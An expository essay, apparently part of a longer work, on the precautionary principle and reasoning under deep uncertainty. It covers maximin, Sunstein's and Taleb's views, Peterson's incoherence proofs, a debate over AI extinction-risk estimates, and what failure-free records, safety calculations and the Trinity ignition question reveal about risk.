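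An advantage of maximin is that the worst outcome stays the same however people divide up the good ones. This helps answer the objection that Gardiner's rule is unnecessary because people who have no idea which outcome is likelier could treat all of them as equally likely and calculate expected value as usual. The result of that calculation depends on how people list the outcomes. In the country's case, if the only outcomes are "flaw" and "no flaw", building has an expected value of −450, so the country still wouldn't build. If people divide "no flaw" into 20 different ways for things to go well, the flaw becomes one outcome in 21, the expected value of building rises to about 48, and the country builds.

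*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner on other grounds, arguing that a handful of precautionary practices used in navigation match people's intuitions better than his single rule does. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) questions the first condition, arguing that worst-case reasoning has a better basis in risk-avoidance than in a dislike of unknown odds. If that is right, a good estimate of the probability wouldn't by itself remove the case for caution.

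### Precautions with dangers of their own

Governments adopted precaution before philosophers had agreed on a rule for it. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote the stronger Wingspread statement, which calls for precautionary measures and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

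In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strongest versions of the principle give no guidance. He described them as requiring regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so these versions forbid every option. Häfele's figures for sulphur dioxide illustrate this, since a government that closed its reactors might burn more coal, which emits the gas.

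Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis works if any risk can trigger the principle and the dangers of acting and not acting are about equal. The usual reply is that hardly anyone defends so broad a principle. Most versions require a serious threat, and the dangers are often very unequal. This answers the objection, but people still have to examine the dangers of the precaution as carefully as those of the technology.

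Sunstein also thought weak versions like Rio's were trivial, because everybody already accepts that people may act without absolute proof. The philosopher Daniel Steel replied that regulators have often used a lack of proof as a reason to do nothing. He also thought that when nobody has probabilities, the weak version rules out any method that needs them, including ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

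Sunstein later proposed narrower principles of his own. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he held that when catastrophic outcomes are possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gave three reasons:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is.
- Politicians delay because the costs come now and the benefits much later.
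- Regulators sometimes have no probabilities to work with.

The first two are reasons for doing expected-harm accounting properly, and only the third is a reason to go beyond it. To apply his principle, officials also have to compare the worst cases with and without the precaution and consider what it would cost.

Sunstein (2006) proposed a second principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. This is much less demanding than a ban, but it helps only if people will learn something useful before the option expires.

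### Why a risk of ruin may be different

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) made a more radical proposal in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They separated ordinary harm from ruin, by which they meant irretrievable failure. If the harm from an action could spread through a whole system, such as humanity or the biosphere, and would be irreversible, they argue that nobody should go ahead without near-certainty that the action is safe, and that those who propose it must supply the evidence. Otherwise, they recommend weighing costs and benefits as usual.

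The word "ruin" comes from gambling, which clearly shows how an average can mislead. Suppose a gambler stakes everything on a bet that triples his money half the time and loses it all the other half. On average, each bet multiplies his money by 1.5. If he does this for ten rounds, he ends up with about 58 times his starting money on average, but he has a 99.9% chance of ending up with nothing. The average is high only because he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning every round.

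Taleb and colleagues concluded that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable, because a society that accepts one small risk will accept the next. This is a good argument against judging each risk separately. But someone who added up the expected harm over the whole series would notice the same danger, so it isn't yet a reason to stop relying on expected values.

For that, they counted the harm of ruin as infinite because ruin lasts forever, so no gain could outweigh it. As with Weitzman's infinite loss, the calculation then can't help anyone choose if every option carries some tiny chance of ruin. They are also inconsistent, because elsewhere in the paper they dismiss a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ as not very worrying, which makes sense only if the harm is finite. Even without infinite harm, their two-part test is still useful for picking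 out the cases that deserve special treatment.

Taleb and colleagues used the test to separate technologies that people often fear together. They thought small-scale nuclear power did not need the principle because an accident would stay local and people had studied the risks thoroughly. They thought genetically modified crops did need it because the plants can spread and breed with wild ones, and because modified varieties made up nearly 90% of American corn by 2014. This shows how much the result depends on the first question. They had a good case that the crops could spread, but a much weaker one that anything spreading from them could ruin the food supply or the biosphere.

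They answered the charge that precaution leads to paralysis by pointing out that someone who crosses a road badly doesn't cause everyone else to be run over. People can keep taking risks and learning from them as long as each failure stays local, which is close to Wildavsky's view. They also preferred removing the cause of a threat to adding something to counter it, because additions can have unforeseen bad effects. That advice is less helpful against an asteroid, where people have to add something or accept the impact.

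They also argued that people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious, not less. Suppose a model predicts no change, ruin would take a change of 4 units for the worse, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 1 unit. The chance of ruin is then about 1 in 32,000. Doubling the typical error raises it to about 1 in 44, and fatter tails would raise it further.

This works only when the model's central prediction is safe. If the model predicts a worsening of 5 units, which is already past the point of ruin, doubling the typical error lowers the chance of ruin from 84% to 69%. Doubt about a model is therefore a reason for more caution when its prediction is reassuring, but can be a reason for less when its prediction is alarming.

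### Peterson's proof

Martin Peterson, a philosopher, tried to show that precautionary rules fail as a matter of logic. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved that they conflict with conditions that any reasonable way of choosing should meet. Informally, the conditions are:

- Ordering: people can rank all the options, allowing for ties.
- Dominance: if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people shouldn't prefer the other.
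- Covariance: other things being equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better.
- Trade-offs: if the non-fatal outcomes of an option get somewhat worse, some reduction in the chance of the fatal one can exactly make up for it.

His first proof is about a strict rule that compares only the chances of a fatal outcome. Imagine two operations that each kill 1% of patients. One cures 90% and leaves 9% no better, while the other cures 9% and leaves 90% no better. Under the strict rule they are equally good, which contradicts covariance. Defenders can easily fix the rule by letting the benefits break ties.

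The second proof is more serious and concerns a weaker rule, under which people prefer the option with the lower chance of a fatal outcome, but only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, the chances aren't negligible and the difference between them is large enough. This rule conflicts with the condition on trade-offs. Many patients would reasonably choose an operation that kills 3% and cures 95% over one that kills 1% and cures 10%. If a difference of two percentage points is "large enough", the rule forbids their choice.

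In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) objected that the condition on trade-offs begs the question because it assumes that people can weigh fatal outcomes against ordinary benefits, which many supporters of precaution deny. In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) pointed out that Boyer-Kassem did not dispute the validity of the proof. Boyer-Kassem stood by his objections in a second reply.

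In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) showed that the conflict arises under much weaker assumptions than Peterson's. He dropped ordering and dominance, and weakened the condition on trade-offs to require only one pair of options, with the same possible outcomes, where people may choose the one that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. Anyone who accepts one such case has to give up the weaker rule.

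Nearly everybody accepts such cases when the catastrophe is one person's death, but it wouldn't be obviously unreasonable to deny that there are any when the catastrophe is the end of humanity. The proofs also cover only choices where people can tell which option is more likely to be fatal. Stewart thinks a rule for harder cases should yield the same advice in these easier ones. But Gardiner's rule no longer applies once people have decent knowledge of the likelihoods, so the proofs mostly don't apply to it.

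Stewart also considers combining trade-offs with caution in two steps. People first keep every option that has the best expected value on at least one probability they can't rule out, and then use a cautious rule to choose among those. Suppose a project would gain 10 if it goes well and lose 500 in a disaster, and cancelling it scores 0. If the chance of disaster is somewhere between 0.1% and 5%, going ahead is best at the low end and cancelling is best at the high end. Both options survive the first step, and the cautious rule picks cancelling. If research narrows the range to between 0.1% and 1%, going ahead is best throughout, so it is the only option that survives the first step. This seems better than pure maximin because people can use whatever they do know about the probabilities.

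### Which possibilities to take seriously

Gardiner's fourth condition, that the outcomes must be realistic, is important because without probabilities people can't dismiss an imagined disaster as too unlikely.

Hansson called an argument supported only by imagination a "mere possibility argument". In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004), an article on nanotechnology, he proposed testing such an argument by asking whether the opposite effect is just as plausible, and whether the same harm might equally well come from some other cause if people don't go ahead. The claim that a new dye might start an epidemic in 50 years has no better grounds than the claim that it might prevent one, so neither should affect the decision.

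Hansson listed features that make the possibilities that pass more serious, such as when the effect is new, has no limits in space or time, or disturbs a complex system that is in balance. A microbe that spreads by itself would have all three. Random disturbances to a working ecosystem are more likely to damage it than improve it, so the possibility that the microbe would help doesn't cancel the possibility that it would do harm.

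The philosopher David Resnik suggested judging a threat's plausibility the way scientists judge a hypothesis, for example by whether it is coherent, precise and similar to things that have happened before. He insisted that this isn't the same as judging the threat probable. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because anyone who calls a threat "realistic" seems to be saying that its probability isn't negligible. Defenders of precaution can accept this, since people can often tell that a chance isn't negligible when they can't say whether it is 1% or 10%. But accepting it means admitting that people are rarely in complete ignorance of the probability.

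### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher who champions the use of technology to improve human beings, proposed an opposite rule in 2004. His "proactionary principle" starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology, not on its inventor. They must assess the technology's risks and opportunities using the available science rather than popular fears. They must also count the losses the restriction would cause, including lost opportunities, and choose measures in proportion to the probability and size of the harm.

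More was right that a forgone benefit can be as real a loss as an accident. But his rule of acting in proportion to a risk's probability is hard to apply when nobody knows the probability. When the evidence can't settle the matter, whoever assigns the burden of proof in effect makes the decision. If critics of a technology have to prove their case and no evidence can exist before the failure, they will always lose. Requiring inventors to prove safety has the same fault, because they can't prove that something new will never cause a catastrophe.

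### One premise, opposite conclusions

The dispute over AI shows this clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They considered three ways to justify such an estimate:

- Forecasters can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened.
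- They can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has a suitable theory of technological progress and how people will govern it.
- They can rely on their own judgement, but their judgements differ enormously.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a record of accurate forecasting.

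Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a forecaster's record could help here. They imagined one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would hugely exaggerate every one-in-a-million danger. Under one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first would come out ahead. Under another, it would take around a trillion.

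They concluded that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Taleb and colleagues, by contrast, considered the unreliability of climate models a reason for stricter policies.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the essay that probabilities can be useful for policy even when the event is unique. The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused the essay of misunderstanding the theory that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. This mostly misses the point, because the essay accepted that people can give a probability to a unique event and objected only that these particular estimates lack the justification governments need. A reader commenting beneath the essay gave a better reply, which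 was that the risk could be high as well as negligible. If policies should be helpful even when the risk is negligible, the reader asked, shouldn't they also be helpful when it is high?

Narayanan and Kapoor answer from political philosophy that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. This argument works only if the case for restriction depends on those numbers and freedom remains the right default even when a mistake would be irreversible. The first condition is doubtful, since Gardiner's rule needs no probability estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. That would be a strong argument if true, but it needs its own evidence because it is a judgement about the same risk that they say nobody can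 reliably estimate.

Ignorance alone doesn't justify caution either. Defenders of precaution have to show that the threat is realistic by some test like Hansson's, that the precaution doesn't risk a comparable catastrophe, and that people could live without the benefits they would give up. They can use Taleb's argument about distrusting models only if their central forecast is of a fairly safe outcome. Someone who already thinks extinction is the most likely result should worry somewhat less on learning that the forecast is unreliable, though perhaps not so much less that they should act differently.

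## What a record without failures can show

Years of operation without a disaster are evidence that a technology is safe, and people who doubt a forecast of disaster often cite them. But even a long record can be consistent with two very different accident rates, as with Weinberg's reactors, so people need a way to work out how strongly a given record supports safety.

### The rule of three

A surgeon who has performed a new operation 30 times without a death can't conclude that it never kills anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advised doctors to divide 3 by the number of patients to get an upper limit on the risk, which is 10% for 30 patients.

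The rule comes from asking which failure rates would make the record surprising. Statisticians usually put the limit at the failure rate *p* for which the chance of *n* clean trials, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For 30 patients, this gives 10%, while the exact limit is 9.5%. The approximation improves as *n* grows.

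After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials requires about three million trials without a failure.

People often call this a "95%" limit because, if the true rate were above it, a record this clean would occur less than one time in 20. That doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit. If 30 people drink bottled water and survive, the rule shows only that fewer than about 10% of bottles are deadly, but nobody thinks the figure might be 9%, because people have other reasons to trust the water.

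*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining these limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose any of a machine's ten parts could make it fail, and engineers test each part 1,000 times without a failure. The limit for each part is 0.3%, so the ten limits add up to 3%. But if the machine's failure rate were 3%, the chance of getting ten clean records would be about one in ten trillion. The proper 95% limit for the whole machine is still about 0.3%.

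### What Laplace assumed

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a formula for the probability that the next trial will fail. Under his rule of succession, this probability is 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* trials without a failure, or about 0.1% after 1,000 trials.

The formula depends on what Laplace assumed about the time before the first trial, which was that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. To get the chance that the next trial succeeds, divide the average chance of *n* + 1 clean trials by the average chance of *n*:

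∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺¹ d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

This assumption implies a 50% chance that the first trial fails and a 90% chance that the system's failure rate is above one in ten. Hardly anyone believes this about an airliner. The assumption also gives no weight to the possibility that the system will never fail, which makes the rule very pessimistic about the distant future. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rule gives about a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one, but only a 0.1% chance of another million.

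When a record contains no failures, the conclusions drawn from it depend heavily on the starting assumption. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice, and recommends using whatever information people have.

### A flaw that may or may not exist

People often worry that a system has one particular flaw. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that it does. This is their *prior*, the probability they assign before seeing the evidence. The flaw would cause a failure in one trial in 1,000, and a system without it would never fail.

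Among 1,000 such systems, we would expect 100 to have the flaw. After 1,000 trials each, about 37 of those 100 will still have a clean record, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 37%. All 900 sound systems will have one too. About 37 of the 937 systems with a clean record have the flaw, so the probability that such a system has the flaw has fallen from 10% to 3.9%.

The table shows how this changes with more trials and with flaws that are harder to detect.

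| Clean trials | Flaw causes 1 failure in 1,000 | Flaw causes 1 failure in 100,000 | Flaw acts only under untested conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 9.9% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.5% | 9.7% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 9.1% | 10% |

In the last column, flawed and sound systems pass the trials equally often, so the probability stays at 10% no matter how many trials a system passes.

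A clean record also changes which flaws people should worry about. If the engineers divide their 10% equally between a flaw that fails once in 1,000 trials and one that causes failures only under untested conditions, 1,000 clean trials reduce the total to about 7%. Almost three-quarters of that 7% comes from the flaw that the trials couldn't reveal.

In the original example, there is now a 96% chance that the system has no flaw and will survive another million trials. Laplace's rule put that chance at 0.1% on the same record. The whole difference comes from the prior, so anyone who relies on a clean record should be able to defend their prior.

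### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Safety engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s, as aircraft makers handed more of the controls to computers. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that this requirement isn't excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from any given critical system, and each aircraft has many of these systems.

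Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that somebody with no useful prior belief who sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should expect only a 50% chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. They would need to see a billion hours without a failure before they could expect an even chance of a billion more.

A strong prior can make up for a short test, but then nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered an engineer who tests a program for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the engineer must believe before the test that the chance is 45.8%, and 1,000 hours without a failure raise it to 50%.

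Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

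The wait is shorter for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to about 16 months. This doesn't help with a flight computer, which handles ten or more inputs every second.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to test a program until it fails, fix the fault, and predict future reliability from the rate of improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to fix 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the common faults early, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error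 only once in 5,000 years of running.

The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in handling the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

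Testing can't establish independence to the required standard either. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would estimate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

One sensible response is to avoid relying on failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines didn't allow designers to assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it another way, such as from a separate safety system.

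Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that their main argument still held. Faster computers allowed much more simulated testing, but people then had to check that the simulator was accurate and that the program checking the answers was right. They also denied having set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Meanwhile, the requirements had become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier.

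### Assuming the worst about the prior

If the prior matters this much, people need a way to use one without claiming to know more than they do. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a family of statistical methods for doing this. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and leaves the rest open. From all the complete priors that fit those beliefs, the assessor then finds the one that makes the system look worst given the observed record.

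Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no flaw but has no idea how often a flaw would cause a failure. The system passes 1,000 trials, and the assessor wants to know the chance that it will pass another 1,000. A flaw that caused frequent failures would probably have shown up already, while a very rare one probably wouldn't cause a failure in the next 1,000 trials either. The worst case is a flaw between these two, which causes about one failure in 1,400 trials and leaves a 97.4% chance that the system will pass the next 1,000. If the system had already passed 10,000 trials, the chance of passing another 1,000 would be at least 99.6%.

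But the assessor can't guarantee more than the original 90% for the indefinite future, however long the record is. A flaw might cause failures too rarely for one to have occurred in the trials so far, but still cause one eventually. This limit matters most for irretrievable failures in technologies that people want to use for centuries.

These methods can be used to increase exposure gradually. In a scheme by Peter Bishop and colleagues, a company would start with a few self-driving cars and use each period of safe driving to justify a somewhat longer period or larger fleet. This limits the damage from an early mistake, but only if the first few cars can't cause an irretrievable failure.

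Weaker assumptions require more clean tests for the same confidence. Under Laplace's assumption, 4,602 clean tests are enough to be 99% confident that a program will handle its next 46 demands. Salako and Muhammad kept only three probabilities from that assumption: that the failure rate is below one in a million, that it is between one in a million and one in 10,000, and that it is higher still. The number of clean tests needed then rose to 46,861.

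If a test fails and engineers fix the fault, starting the count again throws away evidence that the program was unreliable. A company could give almost any product a clean record by restarting the count after every repair. Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed that it is more cautious to count the failure and assume that the fix made no difference. Under Laplace's assumption, one failure then roughly doubles the number of tests needed, to 9,229.

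*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to records from slightly different conditions. In its example, a self-driving car has driven safely through the winter and is about to drive in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter situations are worth about as much as 120 failure-free summer ones. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds almost nothing, because it doesn't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. The car in this example moves from harder conditions to easier ones. A team preparing for a critical try usually has to move from easier conditions to harder ones, which makes it much harder to defend a claim that the new conditions are no worse.

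A record that leaves out important details can mislead even a cautious assessor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. If engineers log each of the monitor's mistakes without noting its type, nobody can tell whether the monitor braked needlessly or missed a real danger. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who try to use such records conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

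When tests may not be independent, more clean tests can reduce an assessor's confidence in a system if the prior evidence is weak, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Suppose a system is acceptable if it fails no more than once in 1,000 runs. A system that only just meets this standard has less than a 1% chance of passing 5,000 independent tests. A system that fails once in 900 runs is unacceptable, but if its tests are so alike that they all pass or all fail together, it has a 99.9% chance of passing all 5,000. The unacceptable system is therefore about 150 times as likely to produce this clean record. An assessor who can't rule out such similar tests should find out how the tests differ before running more.

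### Records that nobody is left to read

A further difficulty applies only to failures that would kill everyone. Nobody would survive such a failure to examine the record, so anyone who checks will find that it hasn't happened. A clean record may therefore seem worthless as evidence about extinction.

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made a version of this argument about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, huge volcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars. Suppose there are 100 planets like Earth. Each has a 50% chance of a disaster during some period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving one and producing people who can study the past. About 50 planets will avoid the disaster, and about five of the others will still produce such people. Only about 9% of these 55 planets will have a disaster in their past, although the true chance was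 50%.

More generally, let *P* be the probability of the disaster and *Q* the probability of surviving it. The share of surviving planets that had the disaster is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). People who treat this share as the true probability underestimate *P* by a factor of (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, which is 5.5 in the example. The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and his colleagues concluded that the historical record is least reliable for the worst disasters.

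The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued against this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He denied that these unobservable histories bias the evidence as survivorship bias usually does. People know that their own planet survived, which was more likely if such disasters are rare, so someone who treats survival as given ignores part of the evidence.

Suppose people think the chance of a disaster was either 50% or 1%, consider both equally likely, and know that any disaster would have killed everyone. If they treat their survival as given, they learn nothing, because all survivors have a clean record either way. If they count it as evidence, the probability of the higher risk should fall from 50% to about 34%, because they had a 50% chance of surviving under that risk and a 99% chance under the lower one.

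An example from the philosopher John Leslie shows why survival might count as evidence. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could never have observed being shot dead, but he could still reasonably suspect that they missed on purpose.

The dispute is harder to settle if the universe contains many inhabited planets, because some people would then be alive to see a clean record even if disasters were common. Philosophers disagree about whether the people on one planet can treat their own survival as additional evidence. Thomas seems to have the better argument for estimating risks on Earth, because the question is about this planet, and people know that it survived. For asteroids, scientists can also study craters on the Moon, where an impact would not have killed anyone on Earth.

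For a new technology, the dispute often makes little practical difference. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause extinction with a probability of one in 1,000 each year. After ten safe years, someone who counts survival as evidence will lower the 10% to 9.9%, and someone who doesn't will leave it at 10%. The dispute matters more if the feared risk is high. If the yearly probability of extinction were 10% instead, ten safe years would reduce the chance of the flaw to 3.7% on Thomas's view. When the yearly risk is smaller and the record is short, nearly all of the final estimate comes from the prior, which people have to get from theory or calculation.

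## How far a calculation of safety can be trusted

A *safety argument* is reasoning or calculation meant to show that a disaster is impossible or very improbable. Scientists usually offer one when they want to show that an unprecedented disaster won't happen, and many of these arguments end in a tiny probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what people should believe after reading a careful report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion.

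They answered that people should usually believe the chance is higher. The scientists who wrote the report have worked out how probable the catastrophe is if their argument is sound. But they may have made an *argument error*, a flaw in the theory, model or calculation on which they rely. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

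The report supplies only P(X given A), so its readers have to estimate the rest. Suppose the argument looks very solid and has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, with a probability of one in a thousand. This gives

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe ever happened, a flaw in the argument would be a far better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

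The table shows roughly how the answer changes with the two estimates that readers have to supply.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | If flawed, 1-in-10 chance of catastrophe | If flawed, 1-in-1,000 chance | If flawed, 1-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 million |

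For the first two kinds of catastrophe, the report's own figure hardly matters. If that figure were one in a trillion instead of one in a billion, the middle entry would still be about one in a million. The figure matters more in the last column, where people have other strong reasons to think the catastrophe won't happen.

Correcting for possible flaws in a safety calculation is important only when the estimated probability is tiny and the harm is enormous. Such flaws might turn a 10% risk into a 10.001% risk, which is a negligible change, and an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire doesn't justify a second report.

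### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers start with a theory of gravity. They combine it with the measured positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and the planets to build a model, and then use the model to calculate a path. The theory might not be accurate enough, the model might leave out a planet that matters, or somebody might mistype a number. Ord and colleagues therefore split the chance that an argument is sound into three parts:

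P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory, for example, isn't exactly true but is good enough for many purposes. If the three probabilities are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the argument has about a 1.2% chance of being flawed.

The distinction is useful because different checks find different mistakes. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, so redoing his sums would not have revealed the mistake. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones. A second person could have caught that mistake by checking the units. Some calculation errors are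 harder to find. A standard search routine in the Java programming language had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only in very large lists.

Nobody had reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues borrowed figures from other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large database of biomedical research. One statistical study estimated that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff made dose errors about 1–2% of the time, despite knowing that a mistake could kill someone. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues thought, based on the hospital figures, that one mistake per thousand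 simple calculations was a reasonable guess for risk analysts.

These figures are old and come mostly from medicine, so they are a weak guide to nuclear physics. They also count different things. A rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion, so anyone who uses the 11% figure for P(not A) should also use a much lower figure for P(X given not A). Still, if the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is one in a thousand, a reader can take the one-in-a-billion estimate at face value only if the chance of a flaw is far below one in a million, and nothing in the record suggests that long scientific arguments are that reliable.

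### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Physicists faced a question of this kind in 1942, while planning the atomic bomb. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release energy. If they released enough, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability of an atomic bomb igniting the air was very low. J. Robert Oppenheimer travelled to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer thought more experiments would be needed to confirm that the air wouldn't ignite. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse by the time of the Trinity test in July 1945, so Wiescher and Langanke think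 that ignition could not be called impossible.

Bethe gave a different account in a 1991 interview, printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He called the idea that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere "absolute nonsense" and said he had been completely certain at the time of the test that it would not. His only worry was that a component he had helped design might fail. He added that Compton had not seen the calculations and had kept worrying.

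The best-known probability in the story is also the least reliable. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating the odds of ignition. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, but Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives it as a limit of three in a million, nine times as high. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Even if Compton did calculate one in three million, the two one-in-a-thousand chances in the earlier example would raise the probability of ignition to about 1.3 in a million, and three-quarters of that would come from the possibility of a flaw.

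Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a detailed argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the test. It isn't clear how much of it they had worked out before the test. Nitrogen fusion can spread through the air only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy that electrons would radiate away. This radiation escapes because the air is transparent to it.

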